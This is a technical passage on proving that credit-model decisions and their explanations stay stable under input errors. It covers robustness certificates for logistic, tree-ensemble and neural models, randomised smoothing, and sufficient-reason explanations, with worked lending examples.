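Running a model on altered copies of an application can show that its decision flips. It can't show that the decision never flips, because there are always copies nobody tried. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers all of them at once. For an application x and a stated set S(x) of inputs around it, the certificate establishes that

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in S(x)

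A search that finds a flip gives an upper limit on r*, the distance from x to the nearest flip, and a proof that there is no flip within some distance gives a lower limit. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports both for a boosted-tree model of diabetes, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On average, the search found flips at a distance of 0.064, the paper's proof method ruled them out within 0.042, and a slower, exact method put the nearest flip at 0.049. Between 0.042 and 0.049 the decision holds but the faster method cannot prove it, so the lack of a proof is not evidence of a flip.

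### Choosing the set of allowed changes

How useful a certificate is depends on the set of input changes it covers. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) measures distance in four ways: the number of inputs changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest single change. The number of inputs changed suits clerical errors, where one field may be badly wrong and the rest are right, while the largest single change suits rounding, which can move every field slightly.

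A lender does better to set the range of changes for each field in that field's own units. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacks a credit model by moving each input by up to 0.05 standard deviations. If utilisation has a standard deviation of 0.20 and income one of 40,000, that allows changes of 0.01 and 2,000, which are both plausible errors. But if the number of late payments has a standard deviation of 0.8, it allows an increase of 0.04 late payments, which is impossible, and excludes an increase of one, which is a common kind of mistake.

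Baviskar locks the fields that an applicant cannot alter, such as date of birth and account age. This is right for manipulation but not for error, because a clerk can mistype a date of birth. A lender worried about both needs two sets of allowed changes. Categorical fields, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home, cannot change by a small amount, so each set has to list the alternatives it allows.

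Related fields also have to be consistent with one another. If a model uses card balance, card limit and utilisation, a set that lets all three vary freely contains applicants who cannot exist. A certificate over such a set is still valid because the set also includes all the real applicants, but some checks will fail only because of an impossible applicant. Leaving out changes that do happen is a worse mistake, because the lender's proof, though valid, does not cover those changes.

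### The linear case

For a logistic regression, the check takes one line of arithmetic. If input i may move by up to εᵢ in either direction and has weight wᵢ, the log-odds can move by at most

|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₙ|εₙ

The decision holds throughout the set if this total is smaller than the margin. If it is larger, some applicant in the set gets the other decision, so the check never returns "unknown" for this model.

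The applicant with a utilisation of 0.45 has log-odds of −1.35, a margin of 0.036 above the cut-off of −1.386. An error of up to 0.01 in her utilisation moves the log-odds by at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so the lender can certify the refusal. If her income may also be wrong by up to 1,000, the log-odds can move by a further 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The total of 0.04 exceeds the margin, so the lender can no longer certify the refusal. For example, with a utilisation of 0.44 and an income of 121,000, her probability of default is 19.9 per cent, and the lender approves her.

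The income error alone doesn't flip the decision either, but the combination does. A lender therefore can't check fields one at a time and assume the decision will stay the same when several are wrong at once.

### Tree ensembles

A single decision tree is nearly as easy to check. The splits on the path to each leaf define a box, which is a range for every input. Checking a decision means looking for a leaf that would reverse it among those whose boxes overlap the allowed set. Chen and colleagues show that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

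Ensembles are harder because each tree divides the inputs differently. Suppose another lender adds up three trees and uses the same cut-off of −1.386:

- Tree 1 gives −0.50 if utilisation is at most 0.44, and −0.40 if it is higher.
- Tree 2 gives −0.40 if utilisation is at most 0.46, and −0.48 if it is higher.
- Tree 3 gives −0.40 if income is at most 121,000, and −0.45 if it is higher.

The same applicant, with an income of 120,000, scores −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 23.1 per cent, and this lender also refuses her. Here the allowed set covers utilisation from 0.43 to 0.47 and income from 118,000 to 122,000.

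A quick check adds up the lowest value that each tree can give within the set: −0.50 − 0.48 − 0.45 = −1.43. That is below the cut-off, so the quick check can't certify the refusal. But no applicant could ever score −1.43. Tree 1 reaches its lowest value only when utilisation is at most 0.44, and tree 2 only when it is above 0.46. These are the combinations that can occur:

| Utilisation | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 at its lowest | Total |
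|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 to 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| Above 0.44, up to 0.46 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −1.25 |
| Above 0.46, up to 0.47 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.45 | −1.33 |

The lowest possible total is −1.35, which is still above the cut-off, so the refusal holds across the whole set.

Chen and colleagues do this bookkeeping with a graph. They draw a point for every leaf whose box overlaps the allowed set, and join two points if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common region, so a combination of leaves can occur exactly when all its points are joined to each other. To save time, their method works out the possible combinations within small groups of trees and applies the quick check across the groups. In the example, combining trees 1 and 2 first gives a lowest value of −0.90, and adding −0.45 from tree 3 gives the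 exact answer.

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier handed the same problem to an integer-programming solver, a general-purpose program for optimising when some variables must be whole numbers. The translation goes like this:

1. Give each split a variable that equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Make the splits on the same input consistent. Anyone with a utilisation of at most 0.44 also has one of at most 0.46, so the first variable can't be 1 while the second is 0. This rules out the impossible score of −1.43.
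3. Give each leaf a variable, and require exactly one leaf per tree to be active, in agreement with the splits.
4. Require the active leaves to add up to a score on the other side of the cut-off.
5. Minimise the distance from the applicant.

The solution is the nearest flip. If it lies outside the allowed set, the lender has its certificate.

Both methods are limited by the number of possible leaf combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of trees. Three trees with two leaves each have eight combinations, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, meaning that no method can be fast on every large ensemble unless P = NP. They show that tree ensembles can encode 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three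 variables. They turn every condition into a tree that gives +1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it fails. The total is positive only if every condition holds, so finding an input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

That result describes the worst case, and typical ensembles can be much easier. Chen and colleagues found that the exact method took 0.06 seconds per case on the diabetes model but 68 minutes on a model of particle-physics data. On the particle-physics model, their own method took 1.3 seconds and proved that the decision would not flip within 79 per cent of the exact distance.

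These certificates cover one applicant at a time, but a lender would also like to check a model before anybody applies. Chandra and colleagues search a model's entire range of inputs for glitches, where the output jumps and then jumps back. This problem is also NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four splits deep, but in most cases their tool could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half. The splits of an ensemble divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and everyone in a region gets the same score. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with a guaranteed limit on the error, how many regions can be paired with another that differs only in chosen inputs but has a score more than a set amount away. A lender could use this estimate to compare two candidate models, but not to find out how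 many customers are at risk, because a region counts the same whether it contains a thousand applicants or none.

### Monotonicity as a proof

Tree 2 in the example lowers the estimated risk as utilisation rises. A monotonicity constraint would forbid this and make the check trivial.

Suppose a model's score never falls as utilisation or late payments rise, and never rises as income rises. The most favourable applicant in the allowed set then has the lowest utilisation, the fewest late payments and the highest income. Everyone else in the set scores at least as high as she does, so if the model refuses her, it refuses them too. To certify a refusal in the example, the lender would run the model once, on a utilisation of 0.43 and an income of 122,000. To certify an approval, it would run the model on the least favourable applicant, who has the highest utilisation, the most late payments and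 the lowest income.

The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the model, so it works for a thousand trees or a neural network. Without the constraint, a set with ten varying inputs has 1,024 corners, and checking them all would still not prove that the decision holds, because it could flip somewhere between them. The constraint also makes the quick check for trees exact. If every tree satisfies it, they all reach their lowest values at the same corner, so the sum of those values is the lowest the whole model can reach.

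This is a proof only if the lender builds the constraint into the model. Observing that the output usually moves in the right direction isn't enough, and even that may not be true. When Chandra and colleagues sampled the tree ensembles in their benchmark, every one was non-monotonic over a substantial part of its inputs. Constraining only some of the inputs still helps. Nair and colleagues constrain six of their network's ten inputs, so the lender could fix those six at their corner and search only over the other four. Unordered categories have no corner, but if there are only a few allowed alternatives, the lender can repeat the check for each one.

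### Neural networks

Exact checking is also NP-complete for common neural networks, so most practical methods calculate safe limits on the output. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer.

Take a tiny network with utilisation u as its only input and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 10u − 4), h₂ = max(0, 10u − 3.5), z = −1.30 + 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂

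At a utilisation of 0.45 the score z is −1.35. If u can be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.46, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest z that these intervals allow is −1.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.1 = −1.43, so interval arithmetic can't certify the refusal. Like the quick check for trees, it combines values that can't occur together, here a low h₁ and a high h₂, although both rise with utilisation.

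Linear bounds preserve that connection. Both units stay above zero throughout the range, so they can be replaced with their formulas, which reduces the network to z = 2u − 2.25. Its lowest value is −1.37, at u = 0.44, and the refusal holds. When a unit does switch on or off within the range, these methods enclose its bent line between two straight ones. This introduces some slack, which accumulates from layer to layer in a deep network. Certificates are more useful for a wider allowed set, but they are also harder to get because more units switch.

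The international standards document ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) reviews ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out a methodology for using formal methods, which include these proofs. Both could help a bank and a vendor agree on how to state and check a claim under the EU's AI Act. However, they don't specify what range of income error a lender should allow for, and they are written for neural networks, while most of the certificates available for credit models are for tree models.

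### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. The lender makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and adopts the majority decision. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every input, and a share p of the copies get the majority decision, that decision holds for every change up to the distance

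R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.887 becomes 1.21.

The formula for R assumes the worst-case model. When the application moves, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among models that refuse a share p of the original cloud, refusals fall fastest for the one with a straight decision boundary at right angles to the movement. R is how far the application can move before that model stops refusing most of the copies.

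The logistic model has this shape. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to utilisation alone, the model refuses 88.7 per cent of the copies of the applicant at 0.45. The formula gives R = 0.01 × 1.21 = 0.0121, which is her true distance from the cut-off at 0.4379. For a model with a curved boundary, the formula never gives more than the true distance and usually gives less.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual drawbacks of randomized smoothing. A lender can only estimate p, typically from 100,000 runs for each case, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, commonly set at 0.1 per cent. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lender can't certify more than about 3.8σ. The paper's method avoids sampling by using stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump depends on one input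 and the noise in different inputs is independent, so the lender can calculate the exact distribution of the total.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the original. To rely on it, a lender would have to decide by majority vote over noisy copies of each applicant's data, and its reasons for refusal would have to describe that procedure.

It need not use a simple majority, however. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the distance for any required share τ:

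R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

A lender could favour applicants in doubtful cases by refusing only when more than 80 per cent of the copies fail. The applicant would still be refused, but the refusal would be certified only to a distance of 0.0037.

This argument doesn't work for categories such as housing status, because bell-curve noise makes no sense for them. The obvious substitute is to replace categories at random, but then the odds that a given copy came from one application and not another can take only a few separate values, and the simple formula becomes an allocation problem over all of them. Certifying the numbers and the categories separately doesn't work either. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample in which each change is within its own certified limit but the two together break the joint guarantee, much like the applicant's errors in utilisation and income. They handle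 both kinds of noise in one calculation, and find that the continuous noise smooths out the jumps that categories cause. Their test on tabular data used census records rather than loans.

### Certificates on credit data

Horváth and colleagues report results for a public credit dataset. They add no noise to the categories, but calculate how far the most damaging category changes could move the score and allow for that much movement. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, which is the percentage of cases in which the model is right and provably stays right, averaged so that both classes count equally.

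| Categories that may change | No numerical change | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.50 | Distance 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 41.7 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Small numerical changes lower the score only slightly, but letting any one of the seven categorical features take any value lowers it by more than 21 points. A lender that refused everybody would score 50 on this measure at every distance, since it would be right about all the defaulters and nobody could flip its decisions. The model scores barely higher than that when one categorical feature may be wrong, and does worse when the numbers can change as well. This is partly because the set of allowed changes is so large. Few lenders expect an error that could turn any category into any other, and allowing only plausible confusions would be a less demanding test.

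The best recent evidence on speed comes from *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), which studies the opposite problem, known as recourse. The aim there is to find out whether any allowed change would turn a refusal into an approval. The paper's exact check is an integer program of the kind described above, with fixed fields, one-way fields and a limit on the total change. A proof that no such change exists is also a proof that the refusal is stable over the set of allowed changes.

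They ran the program on 35,009 refusals by 384 models, using two credit datasets, one income dataset and one dataset of bail decisions. It typically took between 0.9 and 4.1 seconds, and only one case exceeded the 20-second limit. For the models they had trained to offer recourse, 79 per cent of the refused people could gain approval through allowed changes. No allowed change could reverse the refusal for the other 21 per cent or so. The allowed changes could total 10 or 20 percentile points, far more than a typing error, so the share of refusals that are stable against ordinary errors should be higher.

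Baviskar writes that certified methods often scale poorly to financial data with many fields and mixed constraints. That may well be true for large neural networks, but for boosted trees on datasets of this size, certification takes a few seconds per refusal, which is practical at least for a lender that doesn't have to answer instantly.

Hossain and colleagues' results also show a conflict between robustness and recourse, both of which people ask of lenders. On home-equity credit data, a search found changes within the smaller budget for 9 per cent of the people whom a standard boosted model refused. A model trained for recourse raised that to 91 per cent, while accuracy fell from 72.8 to 71.9 per cent. A refusal that an applicant can reverse within a set is, by definition, not robust over that set, so a lender can offer both only by using a different set for each. For example, a refusal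 should withstand a rounding error but change when the applicant spends six months paying down a card.

Some work uses "certificate" more loosely. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), whose tests include three credit datasets, lists "greedy flip robustness" among its certificate metrics. At each step, a greedy search makes the change that seems to bring the decision closest to flipping. It can show that a flip exists, but failing to find one does not generally prove that there is none.

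### Worst cases and likely errors

A failed certificate means that a flip may be possible, but it can still be unlikely. The applicant has no certificate when her utilisation can be wrong by up to 0.01 and her income by up to 1,000. But the decision flips only if both errors are close to their limits and in her favour. If all errors within those ranges are equally likely and the two errors are independent, the chance of a flip is about 0.6 per cent.

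Conversely, a certified decision can still flip, because a certificate gives no information about errors outside its set. The lender can certify her refusal against errors of up to 0.01 in utilisation, but if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the refusal still has the 11 per cent chance of flipping worked out earlier. Nearly a third of such errors are larger than 0.01, so the certificate does not cover them.

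Scher and Trügler, who proposed measuring the probability of a flip, found that it ranked cases differently from the distance to the nearest flip. In their most realistic test, a model predicted fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables, and they used published estimates of the uncertainty in each hour's data. The probability of a flip was very low for most hours and never exceeded 50%. Lenders have no such published estimates for income or utilisation, but they could build their own from corrected credit files and from incomes that they later verified. For categories, Scher and Trügler suggest a table of the probabilities that each recorded value is really one of the others.

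They also warn that sampling fails when a model has many inputs, because nobody can explore the whole neighbourhood of a case. That seems too pessimistic, because estimating a probability doesn't require exploring all of it. With 10,000 random draws, an estimated 11 per cent chance of a flip has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, however many inputs there are. It does get harder to describe how the errors in fifty fields are related. Sampling also can't rule out rare flips. If none of the 10,000 draws flips the decision, the lender can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a flip is below about 0.03 per cent.

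Even a tiny probability is no protection against an applicant who picks her errors on purpose, so deliberate misstatements still call for a certificate.

### Applicants without a certificate

Scher and Trügler imagine an insurer that checks every prediction for robustness and has a person reassess those that aren't robust enough. For the logistic model, the cases to reassess are those in a band around the cut-off. If errors can move the log-odds by up to 0.04, the lender can't certify the decision for anyone with a probability of default between about 19.4 and 20.6 per cent, so a loan officer reviews those cases.

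A fixed band doesn't work for a model with large jumps. The boosted model in the first section puts an applicant at 15.4 per cent with a balance of 4,990 and at 21.4 per cent with 5,010. Both figures are outside the band, so neither version of her application would go to review. A lender using such a model has to select cases for review by their certificates instead of their scores.

Getting better information is often an easier remedy than getting a second opinion. If the applicant at 0.45 sends in a payslip that confirms her income, the possible income error disappears, the total falls back to 0.03 and the lender can certify the refusal. If the payslip shows 124,000, the lender should approve her. Either way, the check has shown the lender which document to ask for. Without new information, a review may only replace the model's arbitrariness with the loan officer's. A small change can also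 move someone across the edge of the band, from automatic refusal to review, but this matters less than a change from refusal to approval.

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) therefore reports two figures: the share of all cases that are both correct and certified, and the share of certified cases that are correct. In its experiments, nearly all the certified predictions were correct. Lenders can't expect the same, because default is much harder to predict. On the home-equity data that Hossain and colleagues used, even the most accurate model was wrong about more than a quarter of applicants.

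The data may also be wrong. Suppose an applicant has a utilisation of 0.40, an income of 120,000 and one late payment that belongs to somebody else. The logistic model gives her a 26.9 per cent probability of default, and the lender can easily certify the refusal against small errors in utilisation and income. Without the false late payment, the probability would be 18.2 per cent and she would get the loan. If the lender had allowed for one wrongly recorded late payment, the certificate would have failed and a loan officer would have reviewed the case. But the lender would then also have to review every other refused applicant who has a late payment and a probability of default below about 29 per cent.

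## Proving that an explanation will hold

The lender in the worked example can certify that it would still refuse the applicant if her recorded utilisation of 0.45 were wrong by up to 0.01. It can't certify the reason it gives her, because the top reason changes from utilisation at 0.45 to income at 0.44, which is within the certified range. A lender that wants stable reasons needs a separate proof, and some such proofs are impossible.

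### How fast an explanation can change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, take their definition of a stable explanation from calculus. Let φ(x) be the list of contributions for applicant x. The explanation is locally Lipschitz at x₀ if there is a number L such that, for every x close enough to x₀,

‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x₀‖

The double bars stand for length, so L is the limit on how much the explanation can change per unit of change in the inputs. Fields in different units can be compared by measuring each in standard deviations. Suppose these are 0.20 for utilisation, 40,000 for income and 0.8 for late payments. In the logistic model, a change of one standard deviation then moves the contribution of utilisation by 0.6 and those of income and late payments by 0.4 each. L is the largest of these, 0.6, for every applicant.

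Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate L by searching near a case for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the distance moved. They limit the search to 40 evaluations per case because SHAP and LIME are slow to run. The search gives a lower bound on L, but an upper bound requires a proof. They also say that no single value of L is right for every use.

A low limit on how fast a model's output can change doesn't guarantee that its reasons will stay in order. The logistic model is smooth, but the contributions of its top two reasons are only 0.02 apart, and the reasons swap at a utilisation of 0.4433. An error of 0.01 in utilisation moves its contribution by 0.03, so the lender can prove that the order will hold only for errors below 0.02 / 3, or about 0.0067.

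The speed limit depends on the model as well as on the explanation method. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that if a model's output has the limit L, its SHAP values have a limit of at most

2 × √d × L

where d is the number of inputs and distances are straight-line distances. Each SHAP value averages differences between two model outputs. When the applicant changes, each output can move by at most L times the distance, which gives the 2. Combining d such values into one length gives the √d.

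The bound can be loose. The log-odds in the logistic model have a limit of √(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.82, so the theorem gives a limit of 2.86 for SHAP, nearly five times the true one. For a model with fifty inputs, the multiplier is 14.

A tree ensemble has no such limit. In the boosted model described earlier, the log-odds jump by 0.4 at a utilisation of 0.50. If two applicants on either side of the split have balances 20 apart, the ratio of the jump to the difference in utilisation is 200. If their balances are 2 apart, the ratio is 2,000. Khan and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which a small share of nearby pairs may exceed the limit. The share can be larger for the explanation than for the model, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some fields blanked out, where the model may behave less smoothly.

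Averaging over noisy copies of a case also limits how fast an explanation can change from one case to another. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for two such methods, SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME. The limit is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of the applicant's own case. *Don't Lie to Me!* (2022) bounds the difference between two cases' explanations by 4L(ε + r) for its own method, where r is the distance between the cases and ε is the size of the region that the method examines around each. As r shrinks to zero, the bound only falls to 4Lε, so nearly identical cases could still get different explanations.

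It isn't obvious that a lender should want a smooth explanation of a model whose output jumps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see the erratic parts, while someone trying to understand the underlying pattern may want to ignore them. An applicant refused because her balance is 10 over a split is closer to the first situation, since a smoothed explanation would hide the reason she was refused.

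### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

People often want to learn from an explanation what to do next. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution "recourse sensitive" if it points towards a change the person can make that helps enough, whenever such a change exists. They prove that for any measure of benefit based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Continuity only forbids jumps, so it is a weaker requirement than a limit on how fast the attribution can change as the input changes.

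Suppose a lender's model rates three-year loans as the riskiest and rejects any application for a term between 30 and 42 months. Applicants can change the term they request by up to 8 months.

- At 33 months, only a shorter term helps, so the attribution must be negative.
- At 39 months, only a longer term helps, so it must be positive.
- Between 34 and 38 months, either change works, so it may have either sign.

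An attribution that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero at some point. An applicant at that point receives advice to change nothing, although a change would get her the loan.

Fokkema and colleagues sketch their proof with the function f(x) = x². A person wants to raise the output by τ and can move by at most δ. If τ is 1 and δ is 2, moving left works for anyone at or below 0.75 and moving right works for anyone at or above −0.75, so the same argument applies. SmoothGrad gives the attribution 2x, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0, so it gives no direction to a person there, who could succeed by moving either way.

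The theorem doesn't cover models whose approved applications form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two approved applications is also approved. In these models, such as logistic regression, each refused applicant has exactly one nearest approval, which changes smoothly as her application changes. If distance is measured in the standard deviations above, the nearest approval for the applicant at 0.45 has a utilisation about 0.8 points lower and an income about 1,120 higher. This advice is stable, but to follow it she has to change two things at once. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most other models in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and even a linear model with one squared term.

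The lender can also give more than one piece of advice. "Ask for 30 months or less, or for 42 months or more" is true for everyone between those terms, and it doesn't have to switch at 36. Fokkema and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary idea, but it seems the easiest solution for a lender. They maintain that jumps in the advice matter even if exact ties are rare. Everyone close to a tie has a near-identical neighbour who gets the opposite advice.

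If they had to choose between recourse and continuity, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because recourse is the purpose of such an explanation. A US refusal notice doesn't have to give advice, so the theorem doesn't justify unstable reason codes.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the decision whatever her other values are. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that some researchers call it an abductive explanation. They usually want a minimal one, in which every value is needed to guarantee the decision.

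The applicant at 0.45 has no late payments, so no change to that field can lower her log-odds. If her utilisation and income stay the same, her log-odds can't fall below −1.35, which is above the cut-off of −1.386. Those two values are therefore sufficient for the refusal. Neither is enough alone, because she would get the loan if her utilisation were zero or her income were 300,000. At 0.44 her log-odds can't fall below −1.38, which is still above the cut-off, so utilisation and income are again sufficient, and both are still needed. The top SHAP reason changes between 0.45 and 0.44, but the sufficient reason contains the same two fields at both.

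Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe how a solver finds a minimal sufficient reason:

1. Translate the model into constraints and start with all the applicant's values.
2. Remove one value and ask the solver for anyone who shares the remaining values but gets the other decision.
3. If the solver proves that there is no such person, leave the value out. If it finds one, put the value back.
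4. Do this once for each field.

Every check is a robustness certificate like those in the previous section, over a set in which some fields are locked and the rest can take any value. A model with fifty fields needs fifty checks. The resulting reason is minimal, meaning no field can be dropped from it, but a different set of fields may give a shorter one. To find the shortest, Ignatiev and colleagues use the counterexamples from failed checks. Any sufficient reason must include at least one of the fields that changed in each counterexample. The program proposes the smallest set of fields that meets this condition for every counterexample so far, tests it, and repeats until a set passes. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of fields.

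For linear models, the shortest reason is easy to find. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) calculate how far each field could move the score towards the other decision. They then keep fields, starting with the largest figure, until the remaining fields together could not move the score across its distance from the decision threshold (the margin). If incomes can go up to 300,000, a change in the applicant's income could lower her log-odds by up to 1.80 and a change in her utilisation by up to 1.35, while a change in her late payments could not lower them. Her margin is 0.036, so only late payments can be left out of the reason.

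Tree ensembles need a general solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method for random forests that writes each tree's paths and the majority vote as true-or-false statements. For boosted trees, another method has the solver search for the highest score the other decision can reach.

A refusal can have several minimal sufficient reasons. Another applicant scored by the logistic model has a utilisation of 0.90, three late payments and an income of 20,000. Any two of these values are enough to refuse her, and none is enough alone. If the solver tries to remove income first, the lender tells her about her utilisation and late payments, but if it tries utilisation first, she hears about her late payments and income. All three pairs are provably correct reasons, so a lender that wants consistent reasons has to fix the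 order of removal in advance. Changing any one value still leaves a sufficient pair, so she needs to change at least two to get the loan.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) has a similar example of a rejected college applicant. A failed essay and a failed interview are together sufficient for the rejection. So is the combination of a low test score, a medium grade average and the failed interview. The failed interview is a necessary reason because it appears in both sets, and neither set is sufficient without it.

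Whether an explanation holds also depends on the range of values the lender considers possible. If incomes can go up to 500,000, the second applicant's utilisation and late payments are no longer sufficient, because a high enough income would outweigh them. A solver that treats linked fields, such as card balance, card limit and utilisation, as independent may list the same reason in several forms. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such links can greatly multiply the number of redundant reasons.

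### Ranges, and reasons that hold only nearby

An explanation such as "a utilisation of 0.45 and an income of 120,000" describes very few people. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens each value in a sufficient reason into the largest range that keeps the guarantee. For the first applicant, the result could be "a utilisation of at least 0.438 and an income of at most 120,000". The wording is the same whether her utilisation is 0.45 or 0.44, and she can also see how far it would have to fall before the guarantee no longer held.

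If the utilisation range is widened first, it uses up the whole margin and leaves no room for a higher income. Starting with income gives a utilisation of at least 45 per cent and an income of at most 123,600, which doesn't cover the applicant at a utilisation of 44 per cent. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes limiting how far the early ranges widen so that later ones can widen too. For the applicant, a compromise would be a utilisation of at least 44.4 per cent and an income of at most 121,800. In tests on 12 datasets, with support vector machines and neural networks, the method covered up to 72.6 per cent more cases than widening each range fully in turn, and took about 56 per cent longer.

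Letting the other fields take any value is a severe test, and many researchers let them vary only within a small distance of the applicant's values. This makes reasons shorter but can make them less stable. Suppose utilisation can be wrong by 0.01 and income by 1,000. When utilisation is 0.45, the margin is 0.036 and neither error alone can flip the decision, so fixing either field guarantees the refusal. When utilisation is 0.44, the margin is only 0.006 and either error could flip the decision, so the sufficient reason needs both fields. The stricter definition gave the same two fields at both utilisation values.

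*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the local definition. Neural additive models add up the outputs of one small neural network per input. The method can therefore rank the inputs by worst-case effect, much as in the linear case, and then find the shortest sufficient reason in few steps. The tests include FICO's data on home-equity credit lines. In one case from this dataset, someone reading the plotted curves might conclude that a single input guarantees the outcome, but small changes in either of two other inputs can flip it. Plots of sampled points also may not show the dip in a curve that causes a flip.

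### Bounds on attributions

A lender that prefers attributions can try to prove a limit on how much they can change. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) does this for the input gradient, the rate at which a neural network's output changes as each input rises. The method runs the interval arithmetic from the previous section forward through the network, then works backwards through the layers, calculating the lowest and highest rate of change at each step. This gives each input a range that contains its gradient for every applicant in the allowed set.

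The tiny network in the previous section has two hidden units. One switches on at a utilisation of 0.40 and adds 5 to the gradient while it is on, and the other switches on at 0.35 and adds −3.

| Utilisation | Range the method gives | Values that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 to 0.46 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.39 to 0.41 | −3 to 2 | −3 and 2 |
| 0.34 to 0.41 | −3 to 5 | −3, 0 and 2 |

In the top row, the lender has proved that the explanation is constant. In the middle row, a tiny change can reverse the sign, so that higher utilisation appears to lower the risk. As with decisions, the method is safe but not exact. The 5 in the bottom row can't occur, because the unit that adds 5 is never on without the other. The method takes only about as long as four ordinary runs of the network.

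Wicker and colleagues tested it on the German Credit dataset, which rates people as good or bad credit risks, and on census data about income. They asked whether someone could push gender into the explanation's five strongest inputs by slightly altering an application. Networks trained in the ordinary way got no useful certificates on either dataset. Only networks trained with a penalty on the width of the ranges got them, and these were no less accurate. The penalty makes a network closer to linear around each case and, in the extreme, produces a linear model.

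These certificates don't transfer directly to reason codes. In the logistic model, the gradient of the log-odds is 3 for utilisation, 0.5 for late payments and −0.01 for income for every applicant. Used as an explanation, this gradient is perfectly stable, but it would give every refused applicant the same reasons. Reason codes depend on how far the applicant is from a reference point, and a bound on the gradient only limits how fast the part that depends on this distance can change.

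*Verified SHAP* (2026) comes closer by proving bounds on the exact SHAP values of a neural network. This would help the lender whose explanation software gives a different fourth reason on each run. If the proven range for the fourth reason is entirely above the range for the fifth, their order is settled for that applicant. The lender would need another proof to cover a slightly different application.

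In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) ask whether the inputs an explanation selects would still support the decision if the model were given more of the application. Their method makes many copies of the application, multiplies each input by a random 0 or 1, and averages the model's outputs. If each input is kept with probability 0.25, revealing one more input changes only a quarter of the copies, so it moves the average by at most 0.25. If the average is 0.80 for refusal and 0.20 for approval, one more input can't reverse the result, but two might.

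Xue and colleagues tested this on image and language models, where hiding most of the input may not reduce accuracy much. In a credit model with ten inputs, each copy would keep only two or three on average, so the averaged model would probably be much less accurate. A lender could keep more inputs, but that would weaken the guarantee.

### Advice that survives a refit

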